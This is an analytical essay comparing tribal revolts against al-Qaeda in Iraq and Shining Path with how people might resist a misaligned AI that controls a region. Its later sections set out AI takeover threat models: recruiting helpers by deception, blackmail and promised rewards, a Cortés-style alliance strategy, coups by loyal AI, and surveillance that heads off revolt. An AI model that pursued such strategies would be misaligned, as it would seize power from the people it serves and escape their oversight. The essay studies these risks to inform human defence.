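Abuse cannot explain why some populations revolt successfully, some fail and others never rise, because it is present in nearly every case. It came before the Anbar Awakening and the rondas campesinas, but also before the four Iraqi attempts that failed and the Peruvian risings that Shining Path punished with massacres. It was also part of ordinary life in Mosul and in many Somali villages where nobody rose. Abuse can look like the cause of revolt because the Anbar Awakening and the rondas are famous for succeeding, and anyone who studies only successful revolts will find abuse before every one of them.

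The same caution applies to protection and organisation. Governments have surely offered protection to many communities that turned it down, but few records of those offers survive. Comparisons within one place, such as Deir ez-Zor in 2023 and 2026, are more reliable because many other factors that could explain the result stay the same. Such comparisons are rare, though, and even in Deir ez-Zor more than one thing had changed.

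Failed revolts are also much harder to find. Outsiders know about the Sheitat because some of them escaped to Turkey, relatives kept lists, and residents later uncovered the graves. If an informer had reported the first few men before they fired a shot, the Islamic State would have executed them as spies, and Abu Hamam would now look like another town that had accepted its rule.

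## How long the new allegiances lasted

Each explanation of the revolts predicts a different aftermath. People who rose because an armed group had abused them should have kept opposing it. Men who fought for wages should have drifted away when the wages stopped, and sheikhs who wanted a patron should have looked for a new one when the old one left. If people revolted because outsiders protected them, their new allegiance should have lasted about as long as the protection. In Iraq, the wages became unreliable after 2008 and the American forces left in 2011. By mid-2014, AQI's successor, the Islamic State, held most of Anbar. In Peru, the patrols mostly kept their new allegiance.

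### From American pay to Iraqi pay

The US military handed the Sons of Iraq over to the government in Baghdad in early November 2008, and many tribes saw this as a betrayal, according to Benraad. The Americans had raised the prospect of long-term jobs in the new security forces, but Iraq's prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki, had promised only to take about a quarter of the men into state service. By the summer of 2010, about 42,000 of the 94,000 men, or 45 per cent, had government jobs, a larger share than Maliki had promised. But the rest had none, and many of the jobs were temporary or seemed demeaning to the men, with pay that was often low or irregular.

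The government also acted directly against the movement, arresting members on terrorism and weapons charges and, in 2010, suspending thousands of their weapons permits in Diyala. Maliki set up tribal councils there to draw men away from the Awakening. He justified the arrests by saying that al-Qaeda and former Baathists had infiltrated the Awakening, which was sometimes true. In January 2011 police arrested an Awakening leader over car bombs that had hit Shia pilgrims in Karbala, and said he was working for the Islamic Army. Benraad is critical of Maliki but considers his fear of a private army outside the state quite legitimate. She also notes that the fiercest criticism of the movement came from other Sunnis, including the main Sunni bloc in parliament, which expected to lose influence to it.

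The Islamic State of Iraq, as AQI now called itself, recruited among these discontented men. Several of them said the group offered about $100 a month more than they were earning. Officials thought thousands might have rejoined the insurgency since 2009, though nobody had a firm figure. Those who rejoined were mostly young and unemployed, while the older sheikhs generally refused.

This is close to what the pay view predicts, but many of those who went back were still drawing government wages, so they can't have left because their pay had stopped. Others said they helped the group so that it would not kill them, especially once the government had forbidden them to carry guns.

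### Killing the leaders and pardoning the rest

Craig Whiteside, of the US Naval War College, thinks the usual account blames Maliki too much. In *The Islamic State and the Return of Revolutionary Warfare* (2016), he argues that the Islamic State itself destroyed the Awakening by murdering its leaders and winning back its followers. It did so from a very weak position. *Sectarianism, Authoritarianism, and the Rise of ISIS in Iraq* puts the group at about 700 fighters at its lowest point, after losing 32 of its top 42 leaders.

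Whiteside counted the deaths of Awakening members recorded by Iraq Body Count, which draws on press and morgue reports. He then compared the deaths in four places with the reports the armed group published for its own supporters. The table gives the national count beside the attacks the armed group claimed in one of those places, Jurf al-Sakhr, a farming district south of Baghdad.

| Year | Awakening members killed, all Iraq | Claimed attacks on the Awakening, Jurf al-Sakhr | All claimed attacks, Jurf al-Sakhr |
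|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 149 | no reports | no reports |
| 2008 | 677 | 6 | 9 |
| 2009 | 254 | 14 | 21 |
| 2010 | 262 | 10 | 23 |
| 2011 | 204 | 20 | 45 |
| 2012 | 221 | 2 | 21 |
| 2013 | 546 | 6 | 69 |

The national deaths over seven years add up to 2,313, less than 3 per cent of a movement of about 90,000, so the group cannot have destroyed the Awakening by depleting its numbers. Its choice of targets mattered more. Of the 250 attacks on the Awakening that the group claimed in the four places, 112 targeted leaders.

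In Jurf al-Sakhr, half of the attacks were killings at close range at night. The Awakening's leader there, Sabah al-Janabi, escaped one attempt in 2009 and was badly hurt by a bomb in 2010. By the end of 2011 he had fled the country, partly because the government's own forces no longer seemed to trust him. The group then turned on the army and police, and the number of people it claimed to have killed in the district rose from 23 in 2011 to 64 in 2013. Whiteside attributes the rise to the soldiers' loss of the local men who could identify people for them.

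American troops stayed in the district until the end of 2011. The group attacked them only twice in four years, both times in early 2008, while it targeted the Awakening's leaders one after another. This fits poorly with a simple version of the protection view. A garrison can help a militia under attack at a checkpoint, but it does much less to protect a man asleep at home. By then the Americans were also there mainly to support Iraqi units.

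Whiteside relies mainly on the comparison with the group's own claims to argue that the group, rather than Shia militias or the government, did most of the killing. The match is looser than the totals suggest. In Karmah, near Fallujah, Iraq Body Count recorded 44 deaths in total and the group claimed 46. But Iraq Body Count recorded 4 deaths for 2008, when the group claimed 25, and 31 for 2013, when the group claimed 11. In Baqubah, the capital of Diyala, the group claimed fewer than half of the 312 deaths. Whiteside lacked 32 months of its reports from there, and he accepts that Shia militias may have killed some of the men. His figures are good evidence that the group ran a long assassination campaign, and they refute the claim that Maliki's government destroyed the Awakening by having its members killed. They don't show how the movement would have fared if Baghdad had paid and trusted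 it.

Clayton and Thomson, in *The Enemy of my Enemy is my Friend*, expect attacks like these when a government arms local civilians, because insurgents shift their violence towards civilians to deter further defections. The group in Iraq also gave its targets a chance to avoid attack by resigning. War on the Rocks describes an Awakening member named al-Jawali, who was phoned by a man claiming to be an al-Qaeda leader and told to resign. He refused. Gunmen later cut off his car on the way to a market and killed him and his three-year-old niece, whom he was trying to shield.

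The group spared most of the ordinary members because it hoped to recruit them. Its leader, Abu Omar al-Baghdadi, first invited them to repent in September 2007, the month the group killed Sattar. The group's chief judge opposed this, holding that the tribesmen were apostates who should get no amnesty. By his own account, he had burned three Sunni men alive in revenge for the killing of three fighters. The leadership dismissed him and kept offering pardons for years.

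It also set up an office for dealing with tribes, which AQI had never had in Anbar. In 2009 one of its envoys toured the countryside south of Baghdad with gifts of robes and headdresses for the sheikhs. According to his reports, which are in captured letters, a sheikh in Jurf al-Sakhr sent his allegiance and told him three times that the group should choose its targets better than it had before. The envoy also asked permission to move against another sheikh, who had rebuffed him and was standing for election on Maliki's list. He had reason to exaggerate his success to his superiors, but less reason to invent a sheikh's criticism of them.

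The group's propaganda took longer to settle on a name for the Awakening. *Nine Bullets for the Traitors, One for the Enemy* (Whiteside, 2018) traces the changes over ten years. In late 2006 the group's reports did not admit that the Awakening existed and called the men it killed in Ramadi "apostate policemen". Its writers then tried a series of insults, including "the Albu Risha police" and "dogs of Anbar". They eventually used "Sahwa", and repeated it until it meant a Sunni who had sold his own people to the Americans and a government under Iranian influence. In 2017 a tribe fighting the Islamic State's branch in Egypt's Sinai asked the branch to stop calling them Sahwa.

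The word had clearly become an insult well beyond Iraq. It is harder to tell whether the insult made anyone in Anbar change sides, since fear and unemployment were pushing people the same way. Whiteside grants that Maliki's government made the charge of treason more believable by harassing Sunni politicians and suppressing protests.

### Anbar in 2013 and 2014

The protests began in December 2012, after security forces raided the home of Rafi al-Issawi, the Sunni finance minister, and arrested ten of his bodyguards. For a year crowds in Anbar demonstrated against arrests under the terrorism laws and the exclusion of former Baathists from public life. On 28 December 2013 the government arrested a Sunni member of parliament at his home in Ramadi, and two days later it cleared the protest camp there. Tribesmen fought the army, which pulled out of the cities. Within days Islamic State fighters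 had entered Fallujah and parts of Ramadi. By late June 2014 the group held at least 70 per cent of the province.

Malkasian's explanation is that the tribes had fallen out with one another. F. G. Hoffman, reviewing his book for the Modern War Institute, quotes his summary that the army lacked numbers and popular support without the tribes, the tribes lacked heavy weapons without the army, and "divided, they fell". Hoffman agrees about the rivalries but thinks Baghdad's oppression of Sunnis and its incompetent army clearly contributed. He is more surprised that Anbar held out for so long.

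Benraad puts more weight on exclusion by Baghdad. She warned in 2011 that if the government abandoned the Awakening's fighters, the insurgency could easily recruit them. Because she made this forecast three years before the fighting of 2014, it deserves more credit than an explanation made afterwards. But she also describes the rivalries. After Sattar's death, both his brother Ahmed and Ali Hatim al-Suleiman, a sheikh from a more prominent family, claimed the leadership. Both had opposed AQI, but in 2014 Ahmed sided with the government while al-Suleiman led a tribal council that fought to keep the army out of Anbar. The army's arrival forced them to choose between resisting Baghdad and relying on it, so Baghdad's conduct turned an old rivalry into a war between former allies.

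Some of the divisions predated the Maliki government's quarrel with the Awakening. The Albu Issa and the Zobai, who had no sheikh on Sattar's founding council in 2006, were among the main tribes fighting the army in 2014, which supports Malkasian. But the Jumayli were also among those tribes, and their sheikh, Mishan, had come home from Jordan in 2007 to fight AQI. Their town, Karmah, returned to Islamic State control in early 2014. Only two Awakening members are known to have died there between 2010 and 2012, so assassination doesn't explain well what happened in the town before the protests. Killings there rose sharply in 2013, when anger at the government was already high.

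The American withdrawal does not explain the timing well either. The last US troops left in December 2011, but the number of Awakening members killed hardly changed in 2012. It more than doubled in 2013, by which time the group was also gaining men and weapons in Syria's civil war. The withdrawal probably had a slower effect, because it removed the only force that could restrain both the insurgents and Maliki.

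Many tribesmen went on fighting the Islamic State. Tribes around Ramadi helped the government keep part of the city until May 2015. The Albu Nimr, who had offered the Americans men as early as 2004, fought around Hit until October 2014, when they ran short of ammunition and the Islamic State overran them. It then killed more than 300 of the tribe, by the Iraqi government's count. The Islamic State never captured the town of Haditha, where the tribes fought alongside Iraqi soldiers and had the support of American air strikes from September 2014.

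These tribes had little to gain from the Islamic State's pardon, and some remembered its killings, so grievance seems to have lasted in places. People still needed help to act on it, much as they had in 2005.

### Villages governed by their patrols

Peru's patrols were not inherently steadier, and many had disbanded when the army stood back in the later 1980s. In the 1990s, however, Shining Path could no longer return as it had then. Computer files that police seized when they captured Guzmán in September 1992 quickly led them to about 90 per cent of its highest-ranking leaders. Fumerton's *Reconstruction and development in the twilight of civil war*, a chapter of his book on the patrols, dates the fall of Sello de Oro, a Shining Path stronghold, to October 1993. After that, the Apurímac valley had its first calm in almost a decade.

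The government also displayed Guzmán to the press in a cage, which destroyed his reputation for invincibility. The mayor of Tambo told Fumerton in 1997 that people had "definitely lost" their fear, and that nobody had been allowed to speak against the party before. Families could now see that their neighbours were no longer afraid either, so they were much less likely to fall silent again.

By then the patrols were doing more than fighting. *Beyond Counterinsurgency* (Fumerton, 2018) reports that where Shining Path had removed the old authorities, the defence committee was often the only institution left. Where the army did not interfere, villagers elected the committee's officers in open assembly and modelled it on the old communal board, with a president, a secretary and a treasurer. In the Apurímac valley, every fit adult from 15 to 70 counted as a member. A committee report from 1995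 lists cleaning a reservoir and an irrigation canal, building a village hall and latrines, and punishing people who had not turned up for the work.

When nearly everyone in a village belongs to the patrol, a commander who steals from the villagers is stealing from his own men and their relatives. Fumerton gives this as a large part of the reason the patrols did not make a habit of robbing the people they guarded. Leaders of neighbouring committees also signed mutual defence pacts, and the paid units took a man from almost every village in a district. These arrangements gradually ended the killings between communities.

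The army provided a second check. Committee leaders had to write to the local base every week, and a patrol visiting another village had to bring back a statement, signed by that village's leaders, saying the men had committed no abuses. Frightened villagers might sign a false statement, but an officer who read these reports would at least know where a patrol had been, which nobody had recorded in 1984.

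Fumerton explains persuasively why universal membership restrained the patrols, but his conclusion that they could not have become criminal gangs is too strong. Many patrols had raided and killed their neighbours in the 1980s under the same kind of communal government. He largely interviewed committee officers and patrolmen in and around Tambo, who would be likely to describe themselves favourably. He also found that where soldiers or a neighbouring village had imposed a patrol, people could sideline it and run their affairs without it. Being able to do this seems a better safeguard than universal membership, though people could do it only once the danger had passed.

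The patrols also took in Shining Path's deserters, known as *arrepentidos*, "the repentant". Many preferred to surrender to peasants because they feared that soldiers would shoot them. Villagers whipped them in public and made them do communal work and join the patrol, where they walked at the front, the most dangerous place in an ambush. A man seen doing this could hardly go back, because Shining Path reserved its worst punishments for deserters. In Iraq, the insurgents offered repentance to men who had joined the government's side.

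### What the state still owed

The Peruvian state was slow to compensate patrolmen for their losses. Soldiers, police and civil servants had long been entitled to payment for injury or death in the war. A decree extended this to disabled patrolmen and the widows of those killed only in 1998, and in 1999 a delegation of commanders had to travel to Lima to press the state to implement it. They argued that they had defended the country and were owed the same as anyone else who had. Many in Ayacucho believed that the committees, not the army, had beaten Shining Path.

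Like the Sons of Iraq, the patrolmen had a grievance against the government. They took it to ministers, but it went unanswered for years. A disappointed patrolman in the late 1990s had very little chance of joining a stronger armed group, and the state had recognised his committee and let him keep his gun.

The committees still exist. A 2022 law recognised them again and made them part of the national public security system. In August 2025 President Dina Boluarte signed an amnesty for soldiers, police and committee members accused of crimes during the war of 1980 to 2000. It protects patrolmen from prosecution and takes a legal remedy away from the families of villagers whom patrols killed. A remnant of Shining Path survives on the cocaine trade in the hills near the Apurímac valley, but it no longer has the hold on highland villages that it had in 1982 or 1988.

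### Whether there was an enemy to go back to

The Sons of Iraq faced a returning insurgency and a government that distrusted them, and their American patron had left, whereas Peru's patrols had a beaten enemy and a state that stayed. The cases differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference mattered most. The most likely is the returning insurgency, because it made the government's distrust and the American departure dangerous. An unpaid militiaman in Diyala could expect a call from an old comrade. Houssam al-Majmaai, who commanded the Awakening there, got a call from a cousin in prison who advised him to rejoin the insurgency, and he declined.

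The patrols' loyalty after 1993 is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than it looks, because almost nothing tested it. The harder test came between 1985 and 1988, when the army stood aside and Shining Path returned. Many villages then did what Karmah did in 2014, though Pichiwillca and Chaca kept their patrols, as the Albu Nimr and the tribes of Ramadi kept fighting in Anbar. But most people in both countries had changed sides when the balance of danger changed, and they could change again for the same reason.

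## The case that an AI's control over people would be fragile

Armed groups in Anbar and Ayacucho needed food, recruits and silence from the people they ruled, which gave those people some power over the groups. An AI that ruled people might need them too. Suppose a misaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with what people want) has gained control of a region or a large part of an economy. It can punish people there and keep rivals out. Some of its subjects run its power supply and repair its machines. Others manage or threaten their neighbours for it because it pays them, has promised them a place in the new order, or frightens them.

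No AI has controlled a population, so anyone who expects such control to be fragile is arguing by analogy with human rulers. The argument has direct evidence only about how far AI systems still depend on human work. Its claims about how the AI's subjects and helpers would act are inferred from wars between people, and its claims about how the AI would act are even more speculative.

### Power stations, chips and repairs

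In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on Cold Takes, that AIs with roughly human abilities could overpower humanity. His argument rested mainly on how many AIs there could be. Whoever trained the first such system could use the same computers to run hundreds of millions of copies, which could earn money, break into computer systems and recruit human allies. People still use the argument, though it predates ChatGPT.

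But the copies would need chips and electricity, which people supply. An essay from AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, argues that an AI that murdered everyone would therefore also kill itself. People run the power plants and make the spare parts. The specialised chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with only a few key firms at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads. *The Silicon Leash*, by the blogger dnhkng, adds that only one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that every advanced chip requires, and that ASML depends on more than 5,000 suppliers.

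This is an argument against killing everyone, and an AI could avoid the problem by ruling people instead. But it would then need the right people to keep working, and the damage from a refusal would depend on who refused. Suppose its chips last five to seven years and their ages are evenly spread. If chipmakers refused to supply new ones, the AI would lose between a seventh and a fifth of its chips in the first year, so it would have months to find other workers or frighten the old ones back. Technicians who cut the power to its data centres could stop it within hours, or as soon as its backup generators ran out of fuel.

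The best recent evidence on this dependence concerns office work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the Fable model a score of 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, which sets AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Fable still fell short on most projects, but the best agent managed only 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

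AI companies also still need people to develop AI. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, and that people remained involved even where AI had taken over parts of the work. Their involvement may make companies look more dependent on people than they are, though, because a company may want an engineer to check work that the AI could have finished alone.

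Other accounts suggest that AI's dependence on people is shrinking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI cannot yet design its own successor unaided, but that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. In August 2026 people were still choosing the research goals, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). By the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

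An AI already in power, though, would need electricians more than researchers. It could stop improving and still rule, unless a rival overtook it, but it could not rule without electricity. The Remote Labor Index covers only work that a person can do at a computer, so an AI with a perfect score would still need people to repair turbines, unless robots could do it. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays Anthropic's report that the new model is substantially better at controlling physical robots, including on tasks it was not specifically trained for. In the company's demonstration, the robots solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. Repairing a power station is much harder, but earlier Claude models were clearly worse at controlling robots.

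In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes "self-sufficient AI" as AI systems joined to enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to maintain and expand themselves without any human labour. At that point, AI would no longer depend on people. No AI is near this today. But an AI might be able to turn on people sooner, once it had enough robots and stored parts to keep some of its computers running while it built the rest. That standard is lower than Cotra's and much harder for outsiders to measure.

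Some people would like to keep AI dependent on humans. A sceptical essay in the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that AI needs people to drive delivery trucks and replace failing servers. A reader replied that this would soon change, and suggested banning humanoid robots to "make sure the computers still need us to maintain them". The reader conceded that some countries might build them anyway. A ban would also give up whatever the robots could produce, and every company would have a reason to want an exemption.

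*Takeover Not Required*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more pessimistic. MIRI has warned about misaligned AI for more than two decades. It expects people to hand over important parts of the economy and infrastructure willingly, and to miss any brief chance to prevent the result. The AI could then use those resources to build power supplies and supply chains that nobody supervises. If MIRI is right, people would lose the power to refuse before most of them had a reason to refuse. This is a forecast, but the companies' own reports do describe people giving AI more of the work each year because it is useful.

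Refusing to cooperate would also harm the people who refused. Villagers who withheld food from Shining Path could eat it themselves, but a crew that shut down a power station to stop an AI would also cut off its own city's hospitals and water pumps. Dnhkng describes the two sides as so dependent on each other that neither can safely end the relationship. The workers with the most useful leverage would therefore be those who could harm the AI without harming everyone else, such as the technicians in its data centres. Because there are few of them, fewer people would have to agree than in a provincial revolt, but an AI could also bribe or replace them more easily than it could a province.

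### Helpers who serve for reward

Karnofsky expected AIs to recruit people by deceiving them, blackmailing them and promising to treat them well after taking charge. Such a promise resembles what AQI offered the poorer sub-tribes around Fallujah. Helpers of this kind have often been unreliable. In January 2026, many Arab fighters in the Syrian Democratic Forces left within days of a stronger army's arrival, although they were still drawing wages.

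An AI's promises might be especially hard to believe. Suppose a helper receives w now and expects a reward R if the AI wins. Let p be the chance that it wins, q the chance that it then pays, and s the value of leaving. The helper stays as long as

w + pqR > s.

For illustration, suppose w is 5, R is 100 and s is 30. If the AI has an 80 per cent chance of winning and a 50 per cent chance of paying, staying is worth 45, which is more than s, so the helper stays. If the chance of winning drops to 40 per cent, staying is worth 25, which is less than s, so the helper leaves, as men desert a losing side.

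The helper may also have reason to leave when the AI is close to winning. An AI that has nearly replaced human workers might have a 95 per cent chance of victory, but it would have little reason to pay people it no longer needed. If the chance of payment has dropped to 10 per cent, staying is worth 14.5. Christia's rule for alliances between armed groups leads to the same conclusion, since it is dangerous to help a partner strong enough to take everything after the victory. A helper who thought this through would want to leave while the AI still depended on people.

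Governments could encourage this by offering pardons and protection. The Islamic State of Iraq won back some of the Awakening's men with pardons, and Peru's patrols took in Shining Path's deserters. But people would also have to believe the government, and Baghdad's failure to employ some of the Awakening's men after 2008 would give them reason to be careful.

We can't tell from this how many helpers would think so far ahead. A person with debts may care much more about w than about R, and AQI kept thousands of members on very low pay. The value of leaving would also fall as the AI grew stronger, because it could punish deserters more easily. In the example, a helper who expected no reward would still stay if leaving were worth less than the 5 received now. That helper would be serving from fear. Fear can hold an organisation together for years and then fail very quickly, as it apparently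 did in the Shining Path platoons that handed over their commanders. But it failed there because each man came to believe that the others wanted to leave too.

Many of the people an AI depended on might not think of themselves as its helpers. An electrician paid an ordinary wage, for example, would not be working for a reward the AI had promised or waiting for it to win. The electrician would have no loyalty to the AI, but would need a reason to stop work other than doubt that the AI would win or keep its promises.

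### Harm as a by-product

An AI could prey on people without hating them. If it wanted more computing power for some purpose of its own, it might take farmland for solar panels, electricity from homes, or people's income from work it could now do. MIRI's essay predicts that AIs will be able to commandeer resources like this. Whether a real AI would do so depends on aims that nobody can yet predict, so this step of the argument is conjecture. The historical cases support the next step, that people can turn against a ruler whose plans harm them incidentally. Shining Path closed markets to starve the cities, and the farmers of the Apurímac valley mattered to that plan only because their crops went to those cities.

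An indifferent ruler might also misjudge how much people would accept. Shining Path's cadres kept executing people whom villagers had begged them to spare, because the villagers' reasons didn't matter under the party's doctrine. An AI could understand such reasons perfectly and still disregard them.

But the argument from predation conflicts with the argument from dependence. An AI that needed people's work would have a good reason to treat them well, like Olson's stationary bandit. If it understood its position, it would avoid provoking people who could hurt it, and would start taking more from them only when it needed them less. By then, a refusal to work would do it much less harm. Its control would be fragile only if it preyed on people while it still depended on them.

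It might do so by mistake, or because a rival's progress forced it to hurry. It might also harm people whose work it did not need, such as farmers whose land it wanted, while paying its technicians generously. The farmers could not stop it by withholding their labour, but some technicians would be related to them. At Allpachaka in Ayacucho, relatives of executed men turned against Shining Path. An AI would have to keep its technicians' whole families content, which is harder than paying one member well.

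Much of the harm might also be hard to blame on anyone. People in Vinchos and Sacsamarca knew who had killed their neighbours and where to find the killers. Someone whose electricity bill doubles or whose employer closes may not know that an AI's decisions caused it. And economic harm alone did not start the revolt in the Apurímac valley.

### Rival states, companies and AIs

In Iraq and Syria, revolts with a strong patron nearby did much better than those without one. If an AI ruled only part of the world, a revolt against it would have several possible patrons. A neighbouring state could offer soldiers, refuge and weapons. A rival company could offer computing power and AI systems, which might find weak points in the ruling AI's defences or warn people before it acted against them. Another AI might also help for its own reasons.

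This is also an inference, but the number of competitors makes it plausible. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, one American company dominates the race. The newer one gives that company two strong competitors, each a month behind, because several firms were close to the lead at the start of 2026. A scenario cannot show what will happen, but one with close rivals fits the current industry better than one with a single dominant company, and it leaves room for a challenger.

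An AI's rivals might not help the people it controls, though. Two AIs that could seriously damage each other might prefer to divide territory or resources, and neither would then support people living under the other. A company or state might also decide that supporting a distant revolt was not worth the risk of retaliation. In August 2014, the Sheitat had enemies of the Islamic State on several sides, and none of them came to help.

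People would also have to decide whether to trust whoever offered help. Ramadi's sheikhs had watched American troops for three years before joining them. A population choosing between two AIs might have no comparable experience of either, and a misaligned AI would have a strong reason to pretend to be friendly. Experts might not be able to tell which AI was friendly, because checking the aims of an AI more capable than its examiners is an unsolved problem. People might also refuse a sincere offer from someone who had harmed them before, as most of the Sheitat fighters did when some proposed raising Assad's flag.

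### Cortés and the Aztecs' enemies

The fall of the Aztec empire shows that a new patron can help people overthrow a ruler they resent, and can harm them afterwards. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, brought the case into the discussion of AI. He used it to dispute the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against between 80,000 and 300,000 Aztec warriors. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that the case proves nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not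 changed his overall view.

Cortés's conquest supports the case for fragility if the AI is compared to the Aztecs. The empire took tribute from the cities it had conquered, and some of them, beginning with Cempoala near the Gulf coast, sided with Cortés soon after he landed. Tlaxcala, his most important ally, was an independent state that had fought the Aztecs for generations. A prince who had lost a contest for the throne of Texcoco, one of the empire's three ruling cities, also joined him. These allies had motives similar to those in Anbar, including old injuries and lost positions, and acted on them when an outsider arrived who looked strong enough to make it worthwhile.

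Other city-states stayed loyal to the Aztecs, and some tried to keep out of the war, so resentment of the empire did not decide everyone's choice. Smallpox also complicates the comparison. It spread through the region in 1520, killed people on all sides, wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command, and may have done as much as the alliances to decide the war. But it does not explain why the alliances began, because Cempoala and Tlaxcala had joined Cortés the year before.

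But an AI could equally be in Cortés's position, which is how Kokotajlo used the story. People's willingness to leave a ruler they hate would then be an opportunity for the AI. It could arrive with a small force of its own, offer to help one human faction against another, and let its allies do most of the fighting. The Spanish broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region, which Spain ruled for three centuries. The Tlaxcalans kept some privileges, but they had helped destroy the only nearby power that might have balanced the Spanish.

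People who rose against one AI with the help of another would risk coming under the second one's control. McCary thought that some of Anbar's sheikhs accepted the Americans because they expected them to leave, and they did, eight years after invading. Cortés's men had come to stay, but his allies discovered this only after Tenochtitlan had fallen. An AI might also be willing to leave, but the people it had helped would need a way to remove it if it wasn't.

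## The case that an AI's control would be harder to break

AQI and Shining Path had weaknesses that an AI might not share. Their local men abused people for private reasons. Both groups could punish only a limited number of rebels at once, and both lived off the people they ruled. Their enemies could also get help from outside. If an AI had none of these weaknesses, Anbar and Ayacucho would be poor guides to how its rule might end.

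Human technicians still keep the machines running today. This argument mostly concerns a later stage, in which AI systems have taken over most policing, soldiering and production, and serve a misaligned AI. Nobody has observed such a society. The available evidence comes from states that use AI today, and it covers only surveillance reasonably well.

### Enforcers without relatives or grudges

Much of the abuse in Peru came from local men pursuing their own ends, like the youths in Vinchos who used Shining Path's authority in family quarrels. Copies of one AI system would have no relatives, land or old feuds. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect governments to find AI officials attractive for this reason. If a government can control such systems, they do not take bribes, build up followings or defy their superiors on principle.

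Human enforcers also limit what a ruler can do. A government cannot harm its soldiers' families too much, because the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders or desert, as some Shining Path platoons did. Machines doing the same work would not desert unless something changed their aims.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this point to people who might use AI to seize power, such as a head of state. Coups have so far needed the cooperation of many people, above all soldiers. With enough loyal AI systems, a very small group could do without them. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that such a coup would also make it easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because whoever staged it would have to trust the AI systems and could not easily use people to check them. That AI would start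 with a state's army and police, whereas AQI had to work its way into each town.

Disciplined enforcers would prevent only some of the abuse, though, because leaders can order it. Shining Path's leaders chose to intensify the killing, and their most obedient cadres carried it out. Identical AI agents would apply a bad policy everywhere, without the exceptions that some human enforcers make.

Copies could also share an error. If three human officers each misjudge one case in ten, for unrelated reasons, a majority of them will be wrong in fewer than three cases in a hundred. Three identical copies with the same error rate and the same information will all be wrong in the same ten cases in a hundred. If the error concerned something that mattered as much to people as burial did to Ramadi's tribes, the AI might offend every community on the same day. People could then guess that their neighbours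 felt as they did, which would make it easier to act together.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), first written in 2022, before ChatGPT, is the fullest argument that an AI's loyalty could last. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that such AI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue the same aims for millions of years, partly because an AI might lack the other desires, such as survival and status, that human staff always have. They are less certain of this step than of the rest, since an AI that keeps learning may develop other aims.

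They also assume that somebody has learned how to give an AI the intended aims. A misaligned AI would exist because its makers had failed at this, and it might have the same trouble with any new system it built. An exact copy of the AI would at least start with the same aims.

### When numbers protect nobody

In the earlier household example, a household with a grievance of 20 joined a revolt once five others had, because the possible loss of 100 was spread over all the rebels. If the ruler can identify and punish every rebel, each one's expected loss stays at 100 however many join. That is always more than the grievance of 20, so the household never joins. Even if every household in a town wanted to revolt and knew that the others did too, each would still be safer at home.

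The ruler would not have to be able to punish everyone. Let K be the number of households it can punish in full at the same time, and n the number of companions a household has. Once there are more rebels than the ruler can punish, a household with grievance g and possible loss L joins without pay if

g > LK/(1 + n).

If K is 10 instead of 1, as in the original example, the household needs 50 companions instead of five. In a town of 2,000 households, the threshold disappears when K reaches 400, because each household would still expect to lose 20 even if everybody joined. That is a fifth of the town because the grievance is a fifth of the loss, so a ruler whom people hated more would need to be able to punish more of them.

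Some people would fight anyway. In the model in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), when an authority sees every infraction, people whose boldness at least matches the severity of the punishment do as they like, and everyone else censors themselves, however much they want to dissent. The few bold people would act like the first rioter in Granovetter's crowd, but they would not make it any safer for others to follow. The ruler could lose this advantage by punishing people who obeyed, since they would then have less to lose by fighting.

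Surveillance could stop a revolt earlier still. Villagers around Sacsamarca planned theirs at night in remote places. Kulveit and colleagues think a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect, which would take away the last resort that populations have always had.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI surveillance reduces unrest. It combined records of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, including about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms. Local police bought more of the technology after unrest. This makes its effect hard to measure, because the places with the most surveillance often have the most unrest.

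Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather, since some kinds make unrest more likely and no official can choose them. They asked whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition, and it did. An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition cut the weather's effect by a quarter. A similar increase in facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together cut it by half, while cameras alone had no effect. Facial recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks made no clear difference, so the result probably reflects what the police did with the technology, not how modern or well run the area was.

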